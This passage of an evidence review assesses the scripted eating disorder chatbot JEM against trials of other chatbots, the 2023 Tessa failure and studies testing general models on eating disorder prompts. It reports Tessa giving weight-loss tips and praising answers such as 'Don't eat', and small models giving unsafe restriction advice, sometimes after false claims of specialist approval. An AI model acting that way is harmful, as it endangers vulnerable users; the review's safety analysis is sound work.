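The trial found no significant difference in depression between the groups (P = .251). Its abstract lists depression among the outcomes that improved significantly more with the chatbot, but the P value it gives, .002, comes from comparing the chatbot group's scores at three months with the same group's scores at the start.

Depression fell by 3.6 points in the chatbot group, which was statistically significant, and by 1.5 points in the web page group, which was not. To show that the chatbot worked better, the two falls would have to differ by more than chance would explain. They differ by 2.1 points on a 42-point scale, which chance could easily produce in a trial of 60 people. Sharp and colleagues state plainly in their results that the difference between the groups was not significant, so the fault is in the conclusions and in the abstract, which is all that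 many readers will see.

### Confidence rose at once and then fell

Participants also rated, from 0 to 10, how confident they were that they could change. In the chatbot group, the average rose from 4.9 to 6.5 straight after the session, then fell to 5.3 by one month, losing three quarters of the gain. At three months the average was 5.8, not significantly different from the start.

JEM users gave their second set of ratings straight after the exercise, the same point at which ED ESSI users' confidence was highest. If the ED ESSI researchers had stopped measuring then, they would have reported a moderate to large gain (d = 0.74) without knowing how much of it would last.

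The result is also somewhat encouraging for JEM. People in the web page group answered the same question twice, and their average barely changed, from 5.0 to 5.1. So neither repeating the rating nor half an hour of reading made people more confident. But they knew they had not been given the chatbot, and may have expected less.

Eating disorder symptoms kept falling in the chatbot group while confidence fell back. A brief rise in confidence can therefore accompany a longer benefit, but the size of the rise does not show whether a longer benefit will follow. The groups did not differ significantly in how important they thought it was to change or how comfortable they felt about treatment. Importance ratings started at 8.8 out of 10, so they had little room to rise.

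### Who went on to start treatment

By three months, 28 of the 30 people in the chatbot group had started treatment, compared with 21 of 30 in the web page group (P = .042). Clinics had offered everyone a first appointment by then. All eleven people who had not started gave money as a reason, and four of the nine from the web page group also doubted their ability to recover.

Sharp and colleagues suggest that early improvement made chatbot users more likely to start treatment. This is plausible, since someone who already feels a little better may be more willing to pay for it. But the finding was exploratory and depends on very few people. If one fewer chatbot user had started treatment, the P value would have been about .10. The researchers recorded participants' education but not their income, so they can't rule out that the chatbot group had more money.

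They also compare their 93% with the 70% who entered treatment in an earlier study of a similar session with a psychologist, and say that the chatbot's results seem superior. But 70% of their own web page group also started treatment. The clinics, fees and patients may have differed between the two studies, so this comparison does not show that the chatbot is more effective than a psychologist.

### How far to trust the ED ESSI trial

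The trial was unblinded, so participants and researchers all knew who had been given the chatbot. The researchers did not tell participants their prediction, but someone who joins a chatbot study and receives links to public web pages can probably guess it. All the symptom scores were self-reported, so hope in the chatbot group and disappointment in the comparison group could have affected them.

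The researchers did not conceal allocation either. Allocation concealment prevents whoever enrols participants from knowing which group the next person will join. Without it, a researcher might save a place in the chatbot group for someone who seems keen, perhaps without meaning to. The risk seems fairly low here, because a computer script assigned people after they had consented, and the two groups started with very similar scores.

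The trial was careful in other ways. The team registered it in advance, and 60 of the 63 participants completed it. The chatbot's usability score of 83.8 came from participants randomly assigned to use it, rather than from users who chose to leave feedback. That score is only slightly below JEM's scores, which makes JEM's more believable. Sharp and colleagues recommend that a future trial use a sham chatbot that is just as engaging but has different content.

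No one seems to have repeated the ED ESSI trial yet. The journal's page for *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* lists 26 journal articles that have cited it, and none of their titles suggests a repeat trial. For now, the evidence for ED ESSI is one promising trial by the team that built it.

### Tessa's prevention trial

Tessa's trial was much larger and followed people for longer. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports that researchers randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list. Tessa delivered a shortened version of StudentBodies, an established online programme based on CBT. The researchers encouraged users to have two conversations a week, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Chatbots Show Potential to Prevent Eating Disorders*.

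Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group at both three months (d = 0.20) and six months (d = 0.19). Overall eating disorder symptoms also fell more at three months (d = 0.29), but the difference was no longer significant at six months. The groups did not differ in depression, anxiety or how far women had adopted thinness as an ideal.

The most important result was that, at six months, the odds of still being free of an eating disorder were 2.13 times as high in the chatbot group as in the waiting-list group (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). This does not mean that twice as many women stayed well. If, hypothetically, 80 of every 100 women on the waiting list stayed well (odds of 4 to 1), the odds in the chatbot group would be about 8.5 to 1, or roughly 89 women in 100.

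The Tessa trial is the best evidence so far that a scripted chatbot might prevent eating disorders, and it makes the label "prevention chatbot" on JEM's Australian page more plausible. But Tessa offered a structured course to women the researchers had screened for risk. JEM's users choose from a menu, and more than half of those who answered its feedback survey thought they might already be ill.

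The full course had an effect of 0.20, much smaller than the 0.54 found for Tessa's later single-session version in a study with no comparison group. The two studies used different measures and different people, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the 0.54 was due to Tessa.

Tessa's host withdrew it in 2023 after it gave users dieting advice. Tessa's trial had tested an earlier, scripted version, so its results could not guarantee that a modified version would be safe. Work on prevention chatbots has continued, and TrialX's *Adolescent Chatbot* describes a planned trial in which a team will adapt its existing prevention chatbot for Americans aged 13 to 17 who are at risk but not yet ill. Veeva's listing of the same trial, also titled *Adolescent Chatbot*, gives a target of 400 participants. The planned trial would test younger people than Tessa's did, and many of JEM's users are that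 age.

### Topity, the closest match to JEM's exercises

Topity is a scripted chatbot on Facebook Messenger in which a drawn character, Dandara or Gabriel, leads Brazilian teenagers through eight body image exercises. Users learn to question what they see on social media, challenge unhelpful thoughts and appreciate what their bodies can do. Each exercise takes 5 to 10 minutes, a little longer than JEM's.

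In *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health*, Matheson, Smith and colleagues (2023) gave 858 adolescents access to a chatbot for three days and asked another 857 only to fill in questionnaires. Almost half the participants were boys, and no one had to have body image concerns to take part.

For one of the Topity trial's two measures, chatbot users rated their body satisfaction on a single 11-point scale when they opened Topity and again after an exercise, much as in JEM's surveys. Satisfaction rose by 0.6 points (d = 0.30). Like JEM's results, this is a before-and-after change. The comparison group never gave these ratings, although the abstract describes the improvement as "relative to the control condition".

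Both groups also completed longer questionnaires about how they generally felt about their bodies. On these, the chatbot group did only slightly better. Just after the three days, the difference was 0.13 for positive feelings about appearance, 0.11 for negative ones and 0.01 for feelings about weight. A month later, the differences were 0.26, 0.13 and 0.16, all statistically significant.

The effects of a three-day programme do not usually grow over a month. Matheson and colleagues suggest that mood and confidence improve only after body image does, which could explain why those benefits came later. But dropout is a serious problem for the later results. Only 459 of the 1,715 participants answered the one-month questionnaire, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the missing answers. If teenagers who disliked Topity were more likely to drop out, in ways the model could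 not account for, the estimated benefit would be too large.

Only 327 of the 858 people in the chatbot group opened the chatbot, Topity, even though everyone knew they would be paid for taking part and those who had not opened it received reminders. Those who finished at least one exercise did an average of five. JEM's exercises may likewise appeal almost only to people who have gone looking for help.

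In the Topity trial, adolescents who started with a worse body image benefited more. This is encouraging for JEM because the people who rated its exercises also started out very unhappy with their bodies. Participants who did more exercises did not improve more, so there is no sign yet that repeated use adds much. Topity had reached more than 40,000 young people by the time the trial appeared in 2023.

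### Alex and the parts that get people into care

The chatbot Alex is instead meant to persuade people who probably have an eating disorder to seek treatment. *Effects of Chatbot Components to Facilitate Mental Health Services Use* (Fitzsimmons-Craft, Rackoff and colleagues, 2024) tested four of its components separately in 205 people, comparing those randomly assigned to receive each component with those who were not. The components were psychoeducation, motivational interviewing (questions that draw out a person's own reasons to change), personalized recommendations of services, and repeated check-ins with reminders.

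Only the repeated check-ins made people more likely to report using mental health services over the following 14 weeks. Psychoeducation showed no effect on service use, on how helpful people found the chatbot or on their attitudes to change.

This is the least encouraging result for JEM, which relies heavily on psychoeducation and cannot send reminders because its users are anonymous. But it deserves limited weight, because 205 people are too few to rule out a small effect. JEM's users also seek out information, and may make better use of it than people who receive it after a screening questionnaire. Still, if NEDIC wants JEM to lead more people to treatment, adding an optional reminder might help more than adding information about warning signs.

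The trial also shows that satisfaction is a poor guide to effectiveness. People who received motivational interviewing found the chatbot more helpful than those who didn't, but their attitudes towards change declined more over time. JEM's exercises could likewise do little, or even work against their purpose, despite its good satisfaction ratings.

### Therabot, a generative chatbot

Therabot generates its own replies with a language model that its makers at Dartmouth College trained further on therapy dialogues written by experts. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, describes a trial of 210 American adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

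The Mental Elf's blog appraisal of the Therabot trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, reports that 89 participants were at high risk of an eating disorder at the start. Therabot reduced weight concerns more than the waiting list did (d = 0.82 at four weeks and 0.63 at eight). These are the largest effects on eating or body image concerns against a comparison group in any of the five trials, but the estimates are very imprecise. The confidence interval at eight weeks runs from 0.07 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be trivial or very large.

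Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives average reductions among Therabot users of 19% in concerns about body image and weight and 51% in depression. The comparison with the waiting list is less impressive. Over eight weeks, depression scores fell by 7.93 points with Therabot and by 4.22 points on the waiting list, so more than half of the fall among Therabot users might have happened without it.

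Some of the remaining difference may come simply from a lot of supportive contact. Therabot prompted people every day for the first four weeks, and users sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours on it. People on the waiting list received nothing similar. About 27% of participants were already having other treatment. The trial was not blinded, and its participants may have been unusually open to AI.

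A team member also read Therabot's messages after it sent them. Staff stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Heinz, who is also a psychiatrist, warned in Dartmouth's announcement that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

The trials measured outcomes at different times, in different people, and after very different amounts of use, so the figures 0.82 and 0.20 do not show that generative chatbots work four times as well as scripted ones like Tessa. Comparing the two types reliably would require a trial that randomly assigned similar people to one or the other. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* describes a pilot with a related design, which compared a generative therapy chatbot with an ordinary ChatGPT-based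 one and with no chatbot. It measured depression, anxiety and well-being in people who were not seeking treatment, so it cannot answer the question for eating disorders.

### Newer trials

In *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, Linardon (October 2026) still treats the Therabot trial as the landmark trial of a generative chatbot. Linardon notes that its at-risk participants did not have an established eating disorder, and calls for independent replications and for comparison groups that receive some other support. The review also describes a pilot of WellnessBot, a chatbot based on a language model, with 26 adults who had eating disorders. Their symptoms improved, but the pilot had no comparison group, and some participants reported that the chatbot gave unsupported therapeutic advice.

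The most relevant new trial tested FREED-Mobile, a smartphone tool from King's College London and two other universities that is not a chatbot. It uses short animated videos and psychoeducation to help people aged 16 to 25 recognize an eating disorder and decide whether to seek help. Morrow (2026), in *New smartphone tool could help young people seek support for eating disorders*, reports that the researchers recruited 184 young people with a suspected eating disorder and no previous specialist treatment, and randomly assigned them to four weeks with the tool or to the website of Beat, a British eating disorder charity.

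FREED-Mobile's purpose is close to JEM's, and its trial made the comparison most needed for JEM. NEDIC already has a large website, so it needs to know whether JEM helps people more than that website alone. *A randomised controlled feasibility trial of FREED-Mobile, a smartphone friendly decision tool* found that the tool was feasible and acceptable, and that it might make people more ready to seek help. But feasibility trials test whether a larger trial is practical, and are usually too small to establish whether a tool works.

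Researchers at King's have also looked for ways to help people on waiting lists. *A Socially Assistive Robot for Outpatient Eating Disorder Waiting‐List Support* (Chubinidze, Li and colleagues, 2026), which was also a feasibility trial, compared four weeks of using Purrble, a small robot meant to help people regulate their emotions, with ordinary waiting.

BiotechHunter's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Optimization* lists a much larger chatbot trial for 800 people, led by Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis. The trial will offer some of them eight weeks of guided self-help through a rules-based version of Wysa and is due to finish in July 2029.

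Few trials have tested eating disorder chatbots, and chatbots are still a tiny part of research on AI and eating disorders. *Artificial intelligence in eating disorder research* (Caliskan, Sari and Binokay, 2026) found 66 studies published between 2016 and 2025, only one of them about conversational AI. Its search required terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in the title or abstract, so it could easily have missed a trial that described its product only as a chatbot.

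### What this makes plausible about JEM

JEM's exercises plausibly cause at least some of the improvement that users report straight afterwards. Topity's users improved slightly more than a comparison group after similar exercises. Project Body Neutrality, the 25-minute programme for LGBTQ+ teenagers, also outperformed a convincing alternative immediately after use. Sharp and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 50 randomized trials of single-session interventions for young people's mental health, which found small to medium benefits lasting up to about three months.

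ED ESSI's trial makes it plausible that a scripted chatbot can do more than web pages on the same subject. This matters for JEM because people could read much of its content elsewhere. There is much less reason to expect a single JEM exercise to reduce eating disorder symptoms months later. A JEM exercise takes under five minutes, while ED ESSI took half an hour and Tessa's full course about 80 minutes. Project Body Neutrality was also much longer than a JEM exercise, and its advantage had still faded by three months.

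None of these trials can replace a trial of JEM, partly because the chatbots do different things. ED ESSI assesses symptoms and prepares people for treatment, Alex is meant to get them to a service, and JEM lets them choose between information and ten exercises. Even if ED ESSI as a whole helps people, that does not show that JEM's "Managing unhelpful thoughts" works, although both draw on CBT and share a lead developer.

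The users differ just as much. ED ESSI's participants were mostly adults who had seen a doctor, been referred and joined a waiting list, whereas many of JEM's respondents only suspected that they were ill. JEM's respondents might benefit more because the information is new to them, or less because they aren't yet ready to change. Topity's participants were closer in age to JEM's users, but researchers had invited them, while JEM's users had looked for the chatbot or come across it on a website.

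Averaging the published effects would not reliably predict JEM's effect either. A d of 0.20 against a waiting list may represent a smaller real benefit than the same d against a good website. The effect sizes in ED ESSI's abstract, from 0.15 to 0.53, are mostly changes within the chatbot group, so they should not be averaged with differences between groups.

A trial of JEM would also face practical problems that these researchers have already met. One is parental permission, which JEM's survey required for anyone under 16. Smith and colleagues persuaded their ethics board to waive it for participants as young as 13, because many LGBTQ+ teenagers say that needing permission stops them from getting support. They also had to stop their paid Instagram advertisements after many fraudulent responses, and then checked every response by hand. An anonymous trial on JEM's public web page would make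 such checks harder, though it could avoid much of the fraud by not paying participants.

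## The Tessa failure and what is known about JEM's safety

Tessa, the scripted chatbot that did well in a prevention trial, was on a public website for 15 months before its host withdrew it for giving dieting advice.

### Who built Tessa and who ran it

Researchers at several American universities, including Washington University in St. Louis and Stanford, wrote Tessa's original conversations. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity separate from Canada's NEDIC, funded the work and hosted the chatbot. Cass, a software company formerly called X2AI, operated it for free. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), NEDA began offering Tessa in February 2022 to website visitors at risk of an eating disorder, but not to those it considered ill. Sharp and colleagues date the deployment to June 2023, but NEDA had already taken Tessa down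 by then.

NEDA also ran a helpline, which nearly 70,000 people used in 2022. KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* reports that the helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and that replies could take 6 to 11 days. On 27 March 2023, the helpline's staff formally notified NEDA that they had voted to unionize. Four days later, NEDA told them on a call that they would lose their jobs. In a recording of the call, the board chair described "a transition to Tessa" around 1 June.

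NEDA denied that the union played any part in the helpline's closure and blamed rising demand and legal risk. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, told VentureBeat that NEDA had never intended Tessa to replace the helpline. Staff who heard the word "transition" had good reason to think it would, though NEDA may have meant only that Tessa would remain available after the helpline closed. Thompson later accepted that NEDA's announcements might have caused confusion.

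Tessa was a course on body image. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead its development, told Motherboard it was "an entirely different service" from talking to somebody. When a helpline volunteer tried some of the questions callers often asked, Tessa sent unrelated links.

### What users reported

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the eating disorder field who had been ill herself, tried Tessa after hearing about the helpline. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa's reply mentioned "healthy eating habits" and that, when she asked for details, it gave her weight loss tips. The tips reminded her of the advice she had received on a commercial diet programme at age 10.

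Alexis Conason, a psychologist, then tried Tessa. She told it that she hated her body and wanted help, something she often hears from patients. Conason told the television station KSHB that the reply was about losing weight in a healthy and sustainable way.

The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) notes that someone with a medical reason to lose weight could probably follow such advice safely. It was dangerous here because its likely readers included people with anorexia, who may take a general tip about eating less as permission to restrict further.

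NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May 2023, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots. In a public statement reproduced in CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*, NEDA said Tessa "may have given information that was harmful and unrelated to the program".

Thompson also told VentureBeat that traffic had risen by 600% and that "bad actors" had been trying to trick the chatbot. Some people may well have done so, but a chatbot for this audience has to handle both Maxwell's opening question, which was an obvious one, and Conason's message, which was typical of someone who needs help.

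Cass counted about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged over that holiday weekend, or 0.1%. Counting messages rather than conversations makes the problem look smaller than it was. If conversations averaged 20 messages, there were 1,250 of them, and 25 unhealthy messages spread over ten conversations would have affected one in 125. The rate would be higher still among people who asked about food or weight.

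NEDA said that more than 5,000 people had used Tessa before that weekend without any similar problem being found. However, Monika Ostroff, who ran an eating disorder charity in Massachusetts, had complained in October 2022. She had screenshots in which Tessa divided snacks into healthy and unhealthy, a habit that eating disorder treatment often tries to undo. NEDA passed them on, and the wording was quickly removed.

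### What changed in the software

The original Tessa followed a decision tree and could only send prewritten replies. Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, said the company added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, in 2022. This "enhanced question and answer feature" used generative AI, so Tessa could write answers that its developers had never seen. The Wall Street Journal reported that the change came after NEDA's February launch.

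The three groups gave different accounts of what happened:

| | NEDA | Cass | Original developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generative feature** | Nobody told NEDA, which would not have approved it | NEDA's contract covered it | Their version could not compose replies |
| **Snack advice, October 2022** | Passed on the complaint | It was a prewritten reply | They did not write it |
| **Another bad answer, early 2023** | Does not know which incident Cass means | The generative feature produced it, and Cass dealt with it after NEDA reported it | — |

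Cass was slow to explain the cause. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Thompson quotes Rauws as saying the company was still trying to work out how "a closed system" had delivered weight loss advice. When The Wall Street Journal asked whether Cass had added AI to Tessa, Rauws said some of the company's chatbots were generative, but he did not confirm that Tessa was one of them until the following week.

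Neither Michigan Public nor The Wall Street Journal quotes the contract, so it is hard to say who was right about it. Both accounts could be true if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody told NEDA about this one. In that case Cass would have kept to its contract, but NEDA would still have been offering vulnerable people a product it did not understand.

Rauws also said that the feature drew only on authoritative sources and that its answers included disclaimers. These precautions do little about this problem, because standard medical advice on weight loss can harm someone with an eating disorder even when it comes with a suggestion to consult a doctor.

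Cass said the snack advice was scripted, but the developers said they hadn't written it. It may have come from elsewhere on Cass's platform. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression* describes a module of eating tips in Tess, the company's general mental health chatbot. There is no evidence that Tessa's reply came from this module, but a shared platform creates a risk that content written for one group will reach another. The complaint also shows that scripted replies can be unsafe if they aren't written and checked carefully.

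### Harmless scripts in the wrong place

Tessa had a different fault long before Cass added generative AI. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) reviewed conversations containing 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. The conversations took place from September 2019 to May 2020, when Tessa still used prewritten replies. Seven reviewers read the transcripts and told the team about anything that seemed wrong.

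Much of the trouble came from Tessa praising unhealthy answers. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one answered that it was when she was underweight. The scripted reply began, "It is awesome that you can recognize a moment when you felt confident". Another user, asked to set a small goal for healthy eating, wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa told her to pat herself on the back.

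Each reply suits the answer the writer had in mind, so a clinician who checked the script line by line could easily have approved both. The replies became harmful only when they followed an answer nobody had expected.

The team replaced much of the praise with neutral wording. The user who planned not to eat would now be thanked for thinking about the question, whereas a therapist would have asked about the plan at once. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the new reply no longer rewards the plan but still doesn't address it.

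Tessa also misread harmless messages as dangerous. One user, describing how she would avoid negative talk about bodies, wrote that she was "only hurting myself with these conversations". The phrase triggered a crisis module, which asked whether she had thought about taking her life. She said no, but the conversation kept repeating itself for ten more lines. She then wrote "I broke the bot" and did not return.

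Some faults appeared only after the team changed something else. In January 2020 it added a reminder for users who had not entered an ID number, and people then found they could not stop Tessa from messaging them. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading transcripts regularly even after a chatbot is finished. Their paper came out a month before NEDA launched Tessa, but it is unclear whether anyone followed this advice afterward. Fitzsimmons-Craft was no longer involved in Tessa's development by the time the chatbot failed.

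The review worked fairly well. In the last 26,305 comments, about half the total, the team found only a few minor errors. But reviewers relied on their own judgement, and nobody checked how often two reviewers would flag the same reply. Chan and colleagues do not give an overall error rate, so their study shows what kinds of mistakes a scripted chatbot makes but not how common they are.

JEM's lead developer and two co-authors offer another explanation for these mistakes in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (Sharp, Torous and West, 2023). They argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to judge whether a user's message was positive or negative. In their example, a user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, and Tessa told her to keep recognizing her great qualities.

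This example does not support their argument. Chan and colleagues list that reply as a standard positive response, which Tessa sent whatever the user had written, so a chatbot with no AI could make the same mistake. Part of the solution was to use the algorithm to tell negative answers from positive ones.

### Could JEM fail in the same ways?

JEM cannot make up dieting advice as long as it only sends replies that people have written. Tessa's developers said the same about Tessa, and they were right about the version they had built, but changing the software can remove this protection.

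JEM is in a better position than Tessa was, because Sharp owns it and led the writing of its scripts. No outside company has an obvious reason to add a generative feature. But NEDIC, like NEDA, hosts a chatbot that someone else controls, and JEM depends on Google's Dialogflow to match messages with scripts. An update to the matching could send users to different scripts even if nobody edited the scripts themselves.

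JEM may also be changed deliberately. Sharp and colleagues suggest that future versions could combine scripts with "controlled generative or retrieval-based components" (retrieval means selecting passages from existing texts). This could make JEM better at answering unusual questions, but its current record would no longer apply. Sharp and colleagues warned in 2023 that nobody can assume a chatbot will perform the same after an upgrade. NEDIC could protect itself with a contract that requires its written consent before any such change.

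JEM can still send an otherwise harmless script at the wrong moment. Its exercises continue in the same order whatever the user types, so an encouraging line can follow a disturbing answer, as happened with Tessa. Buttons reduce this risk because the software can't misread them, although a user can still press one that doesn't fit their situation.

Messages about suicide are the most serious case, because a user gets no crisis contacts if the software matches an indirect message to the wrong topic. Both example phrases that Sharp and colleagues give are explicit statements about wanting to die, which are the easiest kind to detect.

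Sharp and colleagues describe JEM's detection as identifying self-harm and suicidal thoughts, but do not mention physical emergencies. Eating disorders can cause dangerous heart problems, so someone who types that she keeps fainting may need a hospital as urgently as someone who is suicidal. JEM might send her a general page about how eating disorders affect the body, and she might stop reading before she reaches any advice to see a doctor.

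### "No adverse events reported by users"

Sharp and colleagues state that users reported no adverse events or harmful outputs during the study. An adverse event is any harm to a participant during a study, whether or not the treatment caused it. They contrast this result with Tessa's failure, but add that "all safety outcomes were not assessed". This could mean they assessed only some safety outcomes or none.

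The statement is probably true, but it is weak evidence that nobody came to harm. Nobody monitored the chats or contacted users afterwards. None of the survey questions that Sharp and colleagues describe were about harm. Respondents could have mentioned harm in the optional comment about satisfaction, but only 28 people wrote one.

People may also fail to recognize harm. A person with an eating disorder may welcome a diet tip because it fits what the illness already makes her want to do. Ostroff, Maxwell and Conason, the three people known by name to have raised the alarm about Tessa's advice, all worked in the field. According to NEDA, thousands of ordinary users had not complained. So for most of its time online, Tessa would have seemed about as safe as JEM does now.

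Nobody knows what share of harmed users would have reported the harm, and a rough calculation shows how much this matters. JEM had 8,194 sessions across the two study periods, with no reports of harm. If every harmed user had told the researchers, a rate of harm above about one in 2,700 sessions would be unlikely. If only one in 50 would have told them, the rate could be as high as about one in 55 sessions.

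The lack of complaints is more reassuring about the content of JEM's scripts than about the timing of its replies. Everyone who chooses a topic sees the same text, so a line of diet advice would reach many people, and one of them would probably object. A badly timed reply may appear in only one conversation, and the person who sees it may not realize that anything went wrong.

Closer monitoring tends to find more problems. In the trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot, staff read the messages and stepped in 28 times. JEM is scripted, so it should produce fewer problems than a generative chatbot, but its researchers had no comparable way to find any that occurred.

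### How to measure JEM's safety

The software that detects risk is the easiest place to start, because testing it requires no users. Clinicians, teenagers and people who have had eating disorders could write several hundred messages that ought to bring up the crisis contacts. Some messages should be direct, while others should contain misspellings or slang, or only hint at danger. Some should describe medical emergencies. The team would also need harmless messages with similar wording, such as "this homework is killing me".

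For each risky message, the researchers would record whether JEM recognized it, sent the stock reply with the crisis contacts, or sent something unrelated. Only the last would be a serious failure. If JEM replied to 300 such messages with the contacts every time, the failure rate for similar messages would probably be below 1%. Real users will always write things the testers did not think of, so the team should keep adding new examples and repeat the test after every software change.

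The test would also help the team decide how sensitive the detection should be. Suppose users type 10,000 messages, of which 20 signal real danger. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would catch 18, miss two and raise about 100 false alarms. That many false alarms would be a serious problem for a service that phones the police, but JEM only shows a list of phone numbers. Many false alarms are therefore acceptable if they avoid missing one person in danger, provided that users can easily return to what they were doing.

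Reading real conversations would reveal problems that no tester had imagined. JEM could ask users at the start whether researchers may read their chat with identifying details removed. The work is manageable, since Chan and colleagues needed at most 60 hours to read more than 150,000 lines. At that pace, someone could read all 44,554 of JEM's interactions from the two study periods in about 20 to 45 hours. The main drawback is that people with the most to hide would often refuse, so the transcripts might miss some of the riskiest conversations.

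Sharp's team could also publish how many people's ratings got much worse after an exercise, since it already has the data. A button labelled "this made me feel worse" at the end of each exercise would get feedback from some of the people who never open a survey.

None of this would show how users fare in the days after a chat. To find out, JEM could invite users to leave an email address, stored separately from their chat, and ask a week later whether they had eaten less, felt worse or sought help. A comparison group that had not used JEM would have to answer the same questions, since some people would have got worse anyway.

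## Tests of general-purpose AI chatbots on eating disorder questions

When JEM cannot match a question, it directs the user back to its buttons. The user can then ask ChatGPT the same question and get a full, fluent answer within seconds. For many people a generative chatbot is the obvious alternative to JEM, so the case for a scripted chatbot depends partly on how well generative chatbots handle questions about eating disorders.

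Linardon cites survey data showing that about one in six community participants had used a general-purpose chatbot to learn about eating disorders or for self-help. In *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice*, Chatterjee and Rascoe (2026) reported for the American radio network NPR on 6 December that the advice people with eating disorders may get from chatbots could make their conditions worse. Tests of chatbot replies support that warning but do not show how often the advice makes people's conditions worse.

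### Small models and 11,712 prompts

In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, three small models whose weights anyone can download. Each of the 11,712 prompts combined a description of the user's situation with a request. A risky description mentioned an eating disorder in the user or a friend, or made a misleading claim, such as that a specialist had approved the request. A risky request asked for help with restriction or was likely to reinforce the illness.

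Software sorted the replies by whether they gave advice or refused. A clinician who specializes in eating disorders then judged whether each reply in a sample of 268 was safe. In the table, "advice" is the share of all replies that gave advice, with or without a warning. "Unsafe" is the share of the advice in the sample that the clinician judged unsafe.

| Description, request | Qwen: advice | Unsafe | Gemma: advice | Unsafe | Llama: advice | Unsafe |
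|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, neutral | 100% | 4% | 95% | 32% | 100% | 30% |
| Neutral, risky | 100% | 71% | 98% | 71% | 84% | 71% |
| Risky, neutral | 54% | 91% | 6% | none in sample | 54% | 67% |
| Risky, risky | 30% | 68% | 17% | 0% | 3% | 90% |

The most worrying results are in the second row, where a user asks for something risky without mentioning an illness. All three models usually complied, and most of the advice was unsafe. This situation is probably common, because many people with eating disorders do not know that they are ill or will not say so.

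The chatbots refused much more often when the user mentioned an eating disorder, but this protection was inconsistent. Qwen gave more advice when the user claimed to be a professional, and users who named less familiar disorders tended to get weaker protection.

Some of the figures reported by Pucci and colleagues are inconsistent. They write that the clinician judged only 44.7% of the reviewed replies safe, but their breakdown implies that more than half were safe, because the clinician judged every full refusal safe. The lower figure seems to cover only replies that gave advice. The software also counted 46% and 70% of Qwen's replies to risky descriptions as full refusals, yet the clinician's sample of 45 such replies contained none. Either the sample was unusual or the software mistook some advice for refusals, in which case Qwen was less cautious than it appears in the table.

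The safety judgements depend on a single clinician, a co-author who knew what the study was looking for. The samples were also small, with 21 to 23 replies per model and condition.

Treating refusal as the safe answer is a more basic problem. In some prompts, a user with anorexia asked whether she could eat an ordinary food. A therapist would probably say yes and ask what worried her about it. A chatbot that declines to answer avoids giving bad advice, but it may leave her more afraid of the food. Pucci and colleagues report that the clinicians they consulted similarly said a reply has to balance safety with empathy.

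The researchers also counted "food noise", a term that usually means persistent, unwanted thoughts about food. They used it for wording that might encourage such thoughts, such as diet talk and rules about when to eat. Nearly every reply that complied contained some, but the word lists include common foods and cooking methods, so almost any dinner suggestion would count. The measure is more informative about talk of restriction and tracking, which fell least when prompts became riskier.

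All three models date from 2024, and their makers have since released newer versions. The results are a warning to anyone building a cheap health chatbot on a small model, but they are weak evidence of how ChatGPT performs today.

### The same question from different people

In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, starting with questions people had asked in 97 posts on an online eating disorder forum. They describe the forum as pro-anorexia, meaning that members may encourage the illness. One of the researchers, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, had helped lead the development of Tessa.

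GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 each answered every question once without a user profile and 16 times with a short invented one. A profile gave two of three facts about the user: race (White, Black or Asian), gender (female or male) and whether body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, was low or high. About 70% of profiles also signalled an eating disorder, for example by mentioning a relapse. Because the question stayed the same, the researchers could see how the profile changed the answer.

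Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rated each reply as low, medium or high risk in seven categories, including general health advice, encouragement of disordered behaviour and help with hiding symptoms. A low rating earned two points, a medium rating one and a high rating none. A reply with four low ratings, two medium and one high would get 10 of the 14 possible points, a safety score of 71%.

With profiles, GLM averaged 82.8%, Gemma 79.5% and Qwen 67.7%. Without them, scores were 6 to 8 points lower and high-risk ratings were about twice as common, even though the posts often contained slang that a clinician would recognize as a sign of illness. Replies scored lowest on general health advice and on encouraging disordered behaviour. They scored highest on symptom concealment, so the models detected obviously bad requests better than cases where ordinary diet advice was dangerous.

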